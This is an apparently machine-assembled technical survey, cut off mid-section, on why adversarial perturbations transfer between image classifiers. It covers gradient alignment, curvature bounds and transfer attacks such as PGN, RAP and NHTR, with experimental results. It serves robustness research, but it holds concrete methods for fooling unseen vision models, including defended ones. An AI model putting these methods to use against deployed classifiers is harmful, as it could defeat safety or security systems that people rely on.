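Adversarial perturbations often transfer from a surrogate model to a separately trained target. Transfer would be rare if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, because both models would need errors at the same isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their ensemble of twelve maxout networks with perturbations computed for one member. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9%, only about 3 points lower than under perturbations computed for all twelve together.

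Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in two steps. First, a perturbation raises a linear model's loss if its dot product with the input gradient is positive, and it causes an error if it is also large enough. Many directions meet this condition, so a perturbation that fools one model has a fair chance of fooling another. Second, models trained for the same task should have similar weights, because a learning algorithm that generalises well arrives at roughly the same weights from different samples of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, so that one direction raises the loss of all of them.

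On this account, two models should often fail on the same images and also choose the same wrong class. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples for a maxout network trained on MNIST. They gave these examples to softmax regression, which is linear up to its final softmax, and to an RBF network, which is strongly non-linear. The table shows how often each model chose the same wrong class as the maxout network.

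| Examples counted | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| All that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only those that fooled both models | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the examples that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network misclassified about 29% of them. These percentages come from dividing the first row by the second.

A model choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree with the maxout network 11% of the time. That baseline is too low, because some digits look alike and almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The RBF network agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network behaves partly linearly, but the agreement could also come from digits looking alike. They claimed only that linear behaviour is a major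 cause of transfer, and acknowledged that it doesn't explain every shared mistake.

### A condition for transfer

Similar gradients are enough for transfer if the target's loss doesn't curve too much. Suppose the attacker moves the image a Euclidean distance e along the surrogate's gradient. Let g be the target's input gradient at the original image and θ the angle between the two gradients. At the start of the step, the target's loss rises by ‖g‖ cos θ per unit of distance. If the curvature of the target's loss is never larger than b in either direction, this slope can fall by at most b per unit of distance. After a distance s, it is therefore at least ‖g‖ cos θ − bs. Adding up the slope over the whole step gives

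rise in the target's loss ≥ e‖g‖ cos θ − (b/2)e²

The same reasoning with a plus sign gives the largest possible rise. The table shows both limits for a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, along with the step length that gives the largest guaranteed rise.

| Curvature limit b | Guaranteed rise, e = 1 | Largest possible rise, e = 1 | Best e | Guaranteed rise at best e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
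| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.225 |
| 1 | None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.045 |

With b = 1 and e = 1, the lower limit is −0.2, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The attack may still succeed, because only downward curvature weakens it and the loss may curve upwards. In a ReLU network, only kinks can bend the cross-entropy loss downwards.

If the target is exactly linear, the transferred step raises its loss by 30% as much as an equally long step along its own gradient. An attacker can make up the difference with a step 3.3 times as long, if the budget allows it and the target remains linear over that distance. Under a max-norm budget, the signs of the slopes matter instead of the angle between the gradients. If the two gradients have the same sign on pixels that account for 65% of the target's total absolute slope, and opposite signs on the rest, FGSM achieves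 65% − 35%, or 30%, of the first-order rise possible with the target's own gradient.

In *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a related condition under which a transferred perturbation changes the target's decision. It too requires the two models' gradients to agree and the target to be smooth.

### Gradient alignment and the target's slope

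Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the first-order part of this condition and tested it on six types of classifier, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type to tell MNIST eights from nines, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the surrogates and the targets.

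Demontis and colleagues found that the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with how much damage a transferred attack did relative to a direct attack on the target. The size of the target's gradients also mattered. Among classifiers of the same type that they could attack directly, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack. Strongly regularised classifiers made better surrogates, even when trained on only a fifth of the images. The results were similar for software that detects malicious Android apps.

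These conditions favoured a first-order theory more than deep networks trained on photographs would. Three of the six classifier types were linear, and the attacks changed the classifier's raw score instead of its cross-entropy loss. A linear classifier's raw score has the same gradient everywhere, so it has no curvature.

Random forests were also vulnerable to transferred attacks on the digits. The inequality cannot explain this, because a forest's output is piecewise constant and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees and found one that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. On the Android apps, where the attack could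 change only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

Gradient alignment also can't explain why transfer between two models is often stronger in one direction. At a given image, the cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate. Yet in the 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations transferred about three times as often from the larger network to the smaller one as in the other direction. The other terms in the inequality can differ with direction, because each target has its own slope and curvature and each surrogate may need perturbations of a different length.

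### Shared adversarial subspaces

If the loss is linear, one can count how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to an error. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss by q times as much as an error requires. A step of the same length in another direction then causes an error if that direction's cosine with the gradient is at least 1/q. The squares of these cosines add up to at most 1 for any set of mutually perpendicular directions, so at most q² of them can cause an error. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved that this maximum is attainable up to rounding, as long as it doesn't exceed the number of dimensions. With q = 5, for example, there can be 25 such directions.

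They used this construction to search for perpendicular perturbations of Euclidean length 5 on MNIST, which is the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by about 0.18. The next table gives the average number of directions they found per image. The last two columns show how often a random combination of those directions, with the same length, fooled each network.

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the target | Combinations that fool the surrogate | Combinations that fool the target |
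|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The fully connected networks thus share a subspace of about 25 dimensions in the 784-dimensional input space where adversarial examples are common. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples fill broad regions. The evidence is weaker for the convolutional networks, which share only about two directions but are closer to the networks used on photographs.

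Tramèr and colleagues also searched for further adversarial directions using the second derivatives of the loss. Because ReLU units have no curvature between kinks, the researchers used a surrogate with smooth units. The best perturbation under the quadratic approximation still pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to it did not fool the network, so the search found no further adversarial directions.

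Another search covered only the linear region around each image, where no ReLU unit switches on or off. It found an adversarial example for 93% of the images, so most of these errors don't depend on crossing into another linear region. But only 17% of the perturbations transferred, compared with about 95% for a single gradient step. This is probably because the search accepts any point beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, however close, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place.

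Measurements of the boundaries support this. Along the adversarial direction, the boundary of one fully connected network was on average 1.64 from the image, and the boundaries of two such networks were 0.32 apart. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum will therefore typically fool both. Even when the target was trained on adversarial examples, the gap was only 0.63, which a perturbation of length 5 can cross. In random directions and in directions towards images of other classes, the boundaries of most pairs of models were also closer to each other than to the image. The boundaries of two models can therefore be similar over a much wider area than their gradients at one image describe.

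Some perturbations that transfer can be made without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST images of 3s and 7s a distance of 4 towards the other class, parallel to the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. All four models are thus partly vulnerable to a perturbation based on the difference between the class averages, which a linear classifier can use.

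### Why the surrogate's curvature matters

The inequality includes only the target's curvature because a single step uses the surrogate's gradient at just one point. An attack with many steps follows the surrogate's loss as it curves, and the target's loss may not curve the same way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured the effect on ImageNet photographs. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks, including the vision transformers ViT and Swin. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

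| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |

The ten-step attack fooled the surrogate almost every time, but it transferred less well than FGSM to all four targets. FGSM even fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the surrogate. Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbation, since the ten-step attack's small steps partly cancel out when they go in opposite directions.

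Curvature in the surrogate's loss can make an attack less likely to transfer. Suppose a perturbation of length e raises the surrogate's loss by r, and the surrogate's curvature never exceeds B. At most (B/2)e² of the rise can come from curvature, so the slope at the original image must account for the rest. If r = e = 1 and B = 0.4, the slope accounts for at least 0.8 of the rise. The perturbation then has a substantial component along the surrogate's gradient, and it will also raise the loss of a target with a similar gradient. If B = 2, curvature could account for the whole rise. The perturbation might then be perpendicular to the surrogate's gradient, in which case similarity between the two models' gradients would not help it transfer.

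*TRS* (2021) turns these ideas into bounds on the probability of transfer. The lower bound increases when the models' gradients are more alike and when their losses are smoother, meaning that their gradients change more slowly. This bound is too loose to predict transfer between real networks because it uses the lowest cosine between the gradients over all inputs and labels. If the gradients point in opposite directions at even one input, the bound doesn't guarantee any transfer.

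Transfer also has an upper bound, which applies to small perturbations and falls as the models' gradients become less alike. Models with perpendicular gradients can still share an adversarial example. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it raises both losses at 71% of the maximum rate. A jagged decision boundary can also stay close to a smooth one even if nearly every piece of the jagged boundary is perpendicular to the smooth one. Smoothness lowers the upper bound and raises the lower bound, so gradient similarity predicts transfer more accurately between smooth models.

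*TRS* uses this idea for defence. It trains an ensemble of networks that vote, with one penalty that makes their gradients perpendicular and another that reduces the largest gradient found near each image. The next table shows the ensemble's accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, with perturbations limited to a max-norm of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalties | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
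| Perpendicular gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perpendicular gradients, small gradient at the image | 73.4% | 15.7% |
| Perpendicular gradients, small gradients near the image | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Perpendicular gradients gave no protection on their own. However, this attack used the gradients of the whole ensemble, so it measured robustness, not transfer between members. The second penalty also makes the loss less steep, which protects each network individually. These figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from reduced transfer.

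### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training can make a network a better surrogate, but only if the training perturbations are small. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained networks with a range of perturbation budgets and found that transfer improved and then declined as the budget grew. They attribute this to a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. At small budgets, the largest eigenvalue of the surrogate's input Hessian falls steeply, while its gradients become only slightly less similar to the target's. At larger budgets, the surrogate is already smooth, so it gains little more smoothness, but its gradients keep diverging from the target's.

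They also compared other ways of training the surrogate. The table gives the success rates of PGD perturbations at 8/255. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Label smoothing trains it to assign a small probability to the wrong classes.

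| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10: VGG-16 | CIFAR-10: DenseNet-121 | ImageNette: VGG-16 | ImageNette: MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 92.2% | 52.1% | 59.3% |
| Input gradient penalty | 93.2% | 96.9% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 99.6% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| SAM and a penalty on the logits' input gradients | 96.6% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 73.1% |
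| Label smoothing (strong) | 46.8% | 63.4% | 9.1% | 7.2% |

A smooth surrogate isn't enough for perturbations to transfer well. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but their gradients less similar to the targets', and transfer became much worse. SAM produced less smooth surrogates than the input gradient penalty did, but its perturbations transferred better on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAM's higher gradient similarity. Combining SAM with the input gradient penalty worked best.

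Adversarial training did not help against every target. At a smaller attack budget of 4/255, it lowered the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's because its training examples lie off the surface on which natural images are concentrated, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target does. Four common ways of altering the training images or labels also reduced gradient similarity, which supports this explanation.

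The largest eigenvalue is a flawed measure of smoothness because it depends on the scale of the loss. If training halved the surrogate's loss everywhere, the eigenvalue would also halve, but a sign-gradient attack would produce the same perturbations. Their theorem avoids this problem by dividing the eigenvalue by the length of the gradient, much like the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues. Without that division, a fall in the eigenvalue may partly reflect a scaled-down loss, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement in transfer comes from lower curvature.

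### Backpropagating as if the network were linear

Kinks can make the gradients of two almost identical networks differ. Suppose a surrogate and a target each add up two ReLU units. In both networks, the first unit receives x₁ + 1. The second receives x₂ − 0.1 in the surrogate and x₂ + 0.1 in the target. At the image (0, 0), the second unit is off in the surrogate and on in the target. The surrogate's gradient is therefore (1, 0) and the target's is (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Once x₂ rises by more than 0.1, the two gradients are identical.

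In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo and colleagues introduced linear backpropagation, which they designed to ignore such differences. The attacker computes the surrogate's output as usual, but computes the gradient as if some of the ReLU units passed every number through unchanged, so those units contribute to the gradient even when they are off. In the example, this gives the surrogate a gradient of (1, 1), which matches the target's.

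The result is not the true gradient of the surrogate's loss, and it can be worse. If the second unit received x₂ − 5 in both networks, it would stay off within any reasonable perturbation budget. The true gradient would then be (1, 0) for both, and linear backpropagation would reduce the cosine from 1 to 0.71. The method helps when the kinks it ignores are close to the image or differ between models. Guo and colleagues reported that it transferred better than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that real surrogates have many such kinks.

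They saw their results as support for the 2014 hypothesis. The improvement shows that perturbations computed on a more linear version of the surrogate transfer better to other networks, but not that the networks themselves are nearly linear. If they were, ignoring their kinks would change little.

### Fragile features that models share

Gradient alignment explains transfer but not why separately trained models have similar gradients. One answer is that they rely on the same patterns in the data. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an argument that classifiers which depend on the same weak features will share the adversarial examples made by perturbing those features.

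Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed the best-known version of this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make this average zero or negative by perturbing every image within the budget. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the attacker can reduce y·f(x) by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.3. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such a feature, since it improves accuracy on unperturbed images.

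Their strongest experiment used training images with labels that look wrong to a person:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image and choose a new class for it.
2. Perturb the image slightly, so that an ordinary network assigns it to the new class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the new class.
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

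When the new classes were random, the second network classified about 63% of the test images correctly. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same new label, such as "cat" for every picture of a dog. A network that had learned from the visible content would then label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The second network still classified about 44% of the test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary images, not just quirks of the first network.

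Ilyas and colleagues then linked this result to transfer. They trained several architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

The features account can explain why gradients align. Suppose two networks both respond to a fragile pattern v, so each gradient has a component along v plus a remainder specific to that network. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated remainders are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the gradients equals the fraction of their squared length that lies along v. The cosine of 0.3 in the earlier example would mean that 30% of each gradient's squared length lies along v. The inequality then gives the effect of a step on the target.

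Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed much of this idea when they attributed the models' similar weights to successful generalisation. The two accounts differ on whether the shared patterns have to be linear. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image as a feature, and their experiment works equally well for linear and non-linear patterns.

Wu and colleagues explain differently why models are sensitive to the same directions. They prove that if two models behave similarly near an image, the directions to which their predictions are most sensitive must overlap. They assume that models trained for the same task behave similarly in this way, and the features account gives a reason why they would.

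The random networks in the earlier theorems have adversarial examples although they have learned nothing from data, so adversarial examples can exist without fragile features. But the gradients of two independent random networks would be almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 on an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation for one would have almost no first-order effect on the other. Near-linearity can make each network vulnerable on its own, but transfer also requires the networks to have something in common, which can come from training on similar data.

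Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which two vulnerable models learn different features. They altered two central pixels of each MNIST 3 and 7, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly, and a quadratic classifier can use it. A linear classifier can't, because neither pixel is informative by itself.

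On the original digits, more than 60% of the adversarial examples for either model also fooled the other. On the altered digits, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model. Fooling both models required adding the two perturbations.

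## Attacks that use curvature to improve transfer

Attacks with many gradient steps can transfer less well than a single large step because they follow bends in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't share. Since 2018, researchers have designed attacks that smooth out or avoid these bends.

More steps do not always hurt transfer. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared FGSM with a five-step gradient-sign attack on ImageNet photographs, at a budget of 15/255. The table shows how often the target model misclassified the attacked images.

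| Surrogate | Target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-101 | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-161 | 13.8% | 11.7% |

Five steps did better in most model pairs, especially between similar architectures, but worse from VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNets. Step size probably matters too. In this experiment, a pixel reached its limit after three steps in the same direction. Later papers mostly use ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a pixel reaches its limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction.

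Wu and colleagues also varied the depth of the surrogate, using fully connected networks on MNIST and FGSM at 40/255. Perturbations from a network with no hidden layers, which is linear up to its softmax, fooled the deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time. Perturbations from a network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. This fits the idea that a surrogate's own curvature reduces transfer, although networks of different depths may differ in other ways.

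### Averaging over neighbours

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the gradient at the current image with the average gradient over copies of it with random Gaussian noise added. This average is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over those copies.

For example, the one-dimensional loss x + 0.1 sin(20x) rises by 1 per unit on average, but its slope swings between −1 and 3. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 narrows this range to between 0.73 and 1.27. A target model whose loss has the same overall trend but different ripples would have a similar averaged slope.

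Averaging gradients doesn't remove curvature that is the same throughout the neighbourhood. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient at x + z is g + Hz, where g is the gradient at x, H is the Hessian and z is the noise. When the noise is symmetric, the Hz terms cancel and the average is just g. The method uses only first derivatives, and averaging changes the gradient only when the curvature varies within the neighbourhood.

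Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, use the neighbours to correct the gradient. At each step they subtract the gradient at the current point from the neighbours' mean gradient, then add the difference to the gradient at the next step. They call this difference the gradient variance, though it is a vector, not a statistical variance. In the example above, a slope of 3 at the current point and a neighbours' mean of 1 give a correction of −2. If the slope at the next step is 2.6, the corrected slope is 0.6. But the correction is one step out of date, so if the slope has dropped to −1, the corrected slope is −3, which is further from the trend.

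Attackers usually combine these methods with momentum, as in MI-FGSM. This attack rescales each new gradient, adds it to the sum of the earlier ones and steps along the sign of the total. It therefore averages gradients along the attack's path instead of around one point. Most later papers build on MI-FGSM and use it as their baseline.

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, tested neighbourhood averaging on its own. Like most of the studies below, they used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on eight other networks, including two vision transformers and three networks defended against transferred perturbations by Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training.

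| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average success on the eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Variance tuning | 99.8% | 48.1% |
| Momentum, average over random neighbours | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Momentum, average over guided neighbours | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Averaging over random neighbours more than doubled the transfer rate and slightly reduced success on the surrogate. The last row shows gradient-guided sampling, Niu and colleagues' own method. It places each neighbour uphill from the current image, along the sign of the gradient at the previous neighbour and at a random distance for each pixel. This requires no more gradients than random sampling.

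### Penalising the gradient's length

Other attacks look for a flat maximum, a high-loss point whose neighbours also have high loss. The usual argument is that the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate has a sharp peak of height 5 with curvature −10 and a broad peak of height 4 with curvature −1. If the target's peaks are shifted by 0.5, the target's loss is 3.75 at the surrogate's sharp peak and 3.875 at its broad one, so the broad peak transfers better despite its lower loss on the surrogate.

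Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, took the idea of seeking flat maxima from research on training, where flat minima in the weights are often associated with better generalisation. They acknowledged that they had no theory connecting flatness to transfer. They measure flatness by the largest gradient norm in a neighbourhood of the adversarial example. Finding this maximum is impractical, so their attack, PGN (penalizing gradient norm), uses random neighbours instead.

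At a neighbour x, the attack tries to maximise

L(x) − k‖∇L(x)‖

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of ‖∇L(x)‖ is Hg/‖g‖, so the gradient of the whole expression is g − kHg/‖g‖. Let v be the unit vector opposite to the gradient, −g/‖g‖. The expression becomes

g + kHv

Replacing the Hessian-vector product Hv with the finite difference (∇L(x + av) − ∇L(x)) / a produces the update

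(1 − k/a) ∇L(x) + (k/a) ∇L(x + av)

The second gradient comes from a point slightly downhill from x. Ge and colleagues got the best results with k/a = 0.5, which makes the update a plain average of the two gradients.

Consider an image with two pixels, gradient g = (0.6, 0.8), and a Hessian with −1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient has length 1, so v = (−0.6, −0.8). With a = 1, the gradient at x + v is

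(0.6 + 0.6, 0.8 − 2.4) = (1.2, −1.6)

Averaging this with g gives (0.9, −0.4). An ordinary sign step would increase both pixels, but PGN increases the first and decreases the second. The next table compares the two steps when each pixel changes by 0.1.

| | Both pixels up | First up, second down |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the loss | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Length of the gradient afterwards | 1.21 | 0.71 |
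| Change in L − 0.5‖∇L‖ | +0.05 | +0.14 |

The loss curves upward along the second pixel, so increasing that pixel's value would make the surface steeper. PGN moves to a flatter point, even though the loss there is somewhat lower than it could be.

The full attack takes ten steps. At each step, it picks 20 random neighbours from a cube three times as wide as the budget, computes two gradients at or near each neighbour, averages all the gradients and adds momentum.

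The published algorithm leaves the distance a somewhat unclear. It divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries and multiplies the result by the step size, 1.6 brightness levels. Taken literally, this spreads a total change of 1.6 levels over the 268,203 values of an image. The two gradients would then be almost identical, and PGN would reduce to neighbourhood averaging. But success rates rose as the second gradient's weight increased to 0.5, so the second gradient must differ from the first. In the experiments, the gradient may have been divided by its average absolute entry instead, which would move each value by 1.6 levels on average.

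The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3. The last column is for a version of Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 10.9% |
| Variance tuning | 74.8% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% |
| PGN | 90.6% | 89.5% | 81.2% | 45.3% |

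PGN also combines well with attacks that average over altered images. Adding random resizing and padding to PGN raised its average success rate across six target models from 72.8% to 81.4%, while resizing and padding without PGN reached 47.0%.

Most of PGN's advantage over momentum comes from averaging over neighbours. In Niu and colleagues' experiment with the ResNet-50 surrogate, PGN reached 73.8% on the eight targets, random neighbours without the penalty reached 63.7%, and momentum alone reached 28.6%.

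Flattening makes an attack less successful when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. In the same study, targeted PGN perturbations succeeded on only 49.5% of images on the surrogate, compared with 98.1% for momentum, and PGN's transferred to the other networks 1.5% of the time on average. The high transfer rates in this field are mostly for untargeted attacks, as are all the other rates given here.

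Ge and colleagues also checked the finite difference against exact second derivatives, in an attack without momentum:

| Penalty | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Time for 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 38.1% | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
| Exact second derivatives | 39.2% | 47.0% | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |
| Finite difference | 37.9% | 45.7% | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |

The approximation kept nearly all of the benefit in a fifth of the running time. However, the penalized objective evaluates the loss at a random neighbour, which the unpenalized attack doesn't do, so some of the improvement may come from the sampling. The two penalties also measure different things on this surrogate, because Inception v3 uses ReLU units and only the finite difference can detect their kinks.

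### Searching for the worst neighbour

A year before PGN, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, had judged flatness by the lowest loss near the adversarial example. Their attack, RAP, has two parts at each step:

1. Search a cube around the current image x for the perturbation n that lowers the surrogate's loss the most.
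2. Compute the gradient at x + n, but apply the step to x.

The update is

x ← Π(x + α sign(∇L(x + n)))

The first part is PGD in reverse, with steps of 2/255. In most of the experiments, the cube extends 16/255 in each direction, so the search takes eight steps. The attack uses the perturbation n only to choose the gradient and doesn't add it to the image.

RAP runs for 400 steps and skips the search during the first 100. Qin and colleagues found that RAP was slightly weaker than ordinary attacks early on. They suggested there is little point in looking for a flat region before the image fools the surrogate.

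RAP is closely related to a gradient penalty. If the loss is linear, its lowest value in a cube extending a distance r from x is L(x) minus r times the sum of the absolute slopes. Raising this lowest value therefore means raising the loss while keeping the slopes small. In the two-pixel example, if RAP's search took one step to PGN's second point, RAP would follow only the gradient there, (1.2, −1.6). RAP doesn't explicitly estimate second derivatives, but curvature affects its update by making the gradient at x + n differ from the one at x.

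In Ge and colleagues' experiments on Inception v3, RAP did better than variance tuning and worse than PGN against every target. It fooled Inception v4 84.5% of the time and ResNet-101 76.5% of the time. In Niu and colleagues' experiment on ResNet-50, its average success rate was 46.1%, well below that of simple neighbourhood averaging. Its success rate in that experiment was 86.8% against DenseNet-121 but only 22.2% against a vision transformer.

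### Penalising the trace of the Hessian

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, Long, Tian and colleagues (2025) measure flatness by the trace of the input Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. They call the attack NHTR.

The trace of a large Hessian is expensive to compute exactly, but random directions give an estimate. If the entries of z are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the average of zᵀHz equals the trace, because each zᵢ² averages 1 and each product zᵢzⱼ of different entries averages zero. The Hessian in the two-pixel example has trace 2. The direction z = (1, −0.5) gives −0.25 and z = (0.5, 1) gives 2.75, so one direction alone is unreliable. Each direction requires only three values of the loss:

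zᵀHz ≈ (L(x + hz) + L(x − hz) − 2L(x)) / h²

NHTR adds the trace of the Hessian H to the loss because the trace can't be positive at a local maximum, as Long and colleagues prove in an appendix. The gradient is zero there and no small move d can raise the loss, so dᵀHd is at most zero in every direction. All the eigenvalues of H are therefore zero or negative, and so is their sum, the trace. Sharper peaks have more negative traces, so subtracting the trace would reward them.

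The proof assumes that the loss peaks inside the budget, but an attack often ends on the edge of the cube, where the loss may still be rising and the trace can have either sign. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is convex and the best perturbation is at a corner, so the trace there is positive. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is also convex between kinks, so its exact trace there is never negative. The negative average traces that Long and colleagues measured on Inception v3 (−5.2 for NHTR, −9.3 for PGN and −12.5 for RAP) must therefore come from kinks within the distance h.

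The final algorithm replaces the random directions with a single one, the direction u of the gradient, because curvature tends to be high along it. NHTR therefore measures curvature in one direction and not the trace, although Long and colleagues say that it suppresses curvature in all directions. With their preferred settings, the objective at each neighbour is

0.3 L(x) + 0.35 L(x + hu) + 0.35 L(x − hu)

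The algorithm treats u as fixed, so the update is a weighted average of three gradients. Like PGN, the attack repeats this for 20 random neighbours at each of ten steps.

Constant curvature affects PGN's update but not NHTR's. On a quadratic loss, the gradients on either side of x differ from g by equal and opposite amounts, so NHTR's update is g, which increases both pixels in the two-pixel example. Moving the image can't reduce curvature that is the same everywhere, so NHTR's update differs from g only where the curvature changes, as with neighbourhood averaging. Moving the image can still shorten the gradient, which is why constant curvature affects PGN.

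The table shows average success rates at 16/255 against five ordinary networks: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, Inception ResNet v2 and the vision transformers Swin and DeiT.

| Surrogate | Momentum | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 31.2% | 53.8% | 64.1% | 69.7% |
| Inception v4 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 29.9% | 62.9% | 69.3% | 78.8% |
| ViT | 41.3% | 58.3% | 62.9% | 67.8% |

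NHTR was 5 to 10 points better than PGN. It also did best on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 8/255, where its perturbations, computed on a ResNet-18, fooled five other networks 91.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for PGN and 61.4% for momentum. None of the attacks was effective at 4/255 against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. NHTR did best, with a success rate of about 11%.

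### Combining two measures of flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that one measure of flatness can be misleading. They combine two:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the difference between the loss at the adversarial example and the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. RAP works with this measure.
- First-order flatness is the neighbourhood's radius times the length of its longest gradient. PGN approximates this one.

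A surface with tiny but steep ripples is flat by the first measure and sharp by the second. Zhang and colleagues worry more about the reverse, a flat patch surrounded by sharp changes in loss, which they call deceptive flatness. The exact first-order measure would be large if there were sharp changes anywhere in the neighbourhood, since the loss can't change by more than the largest gradient norm times the distance. But PGN checks only a few random points, so it can miss them.

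Their attack, AFA, computes four gradients for each neighbour x₀:

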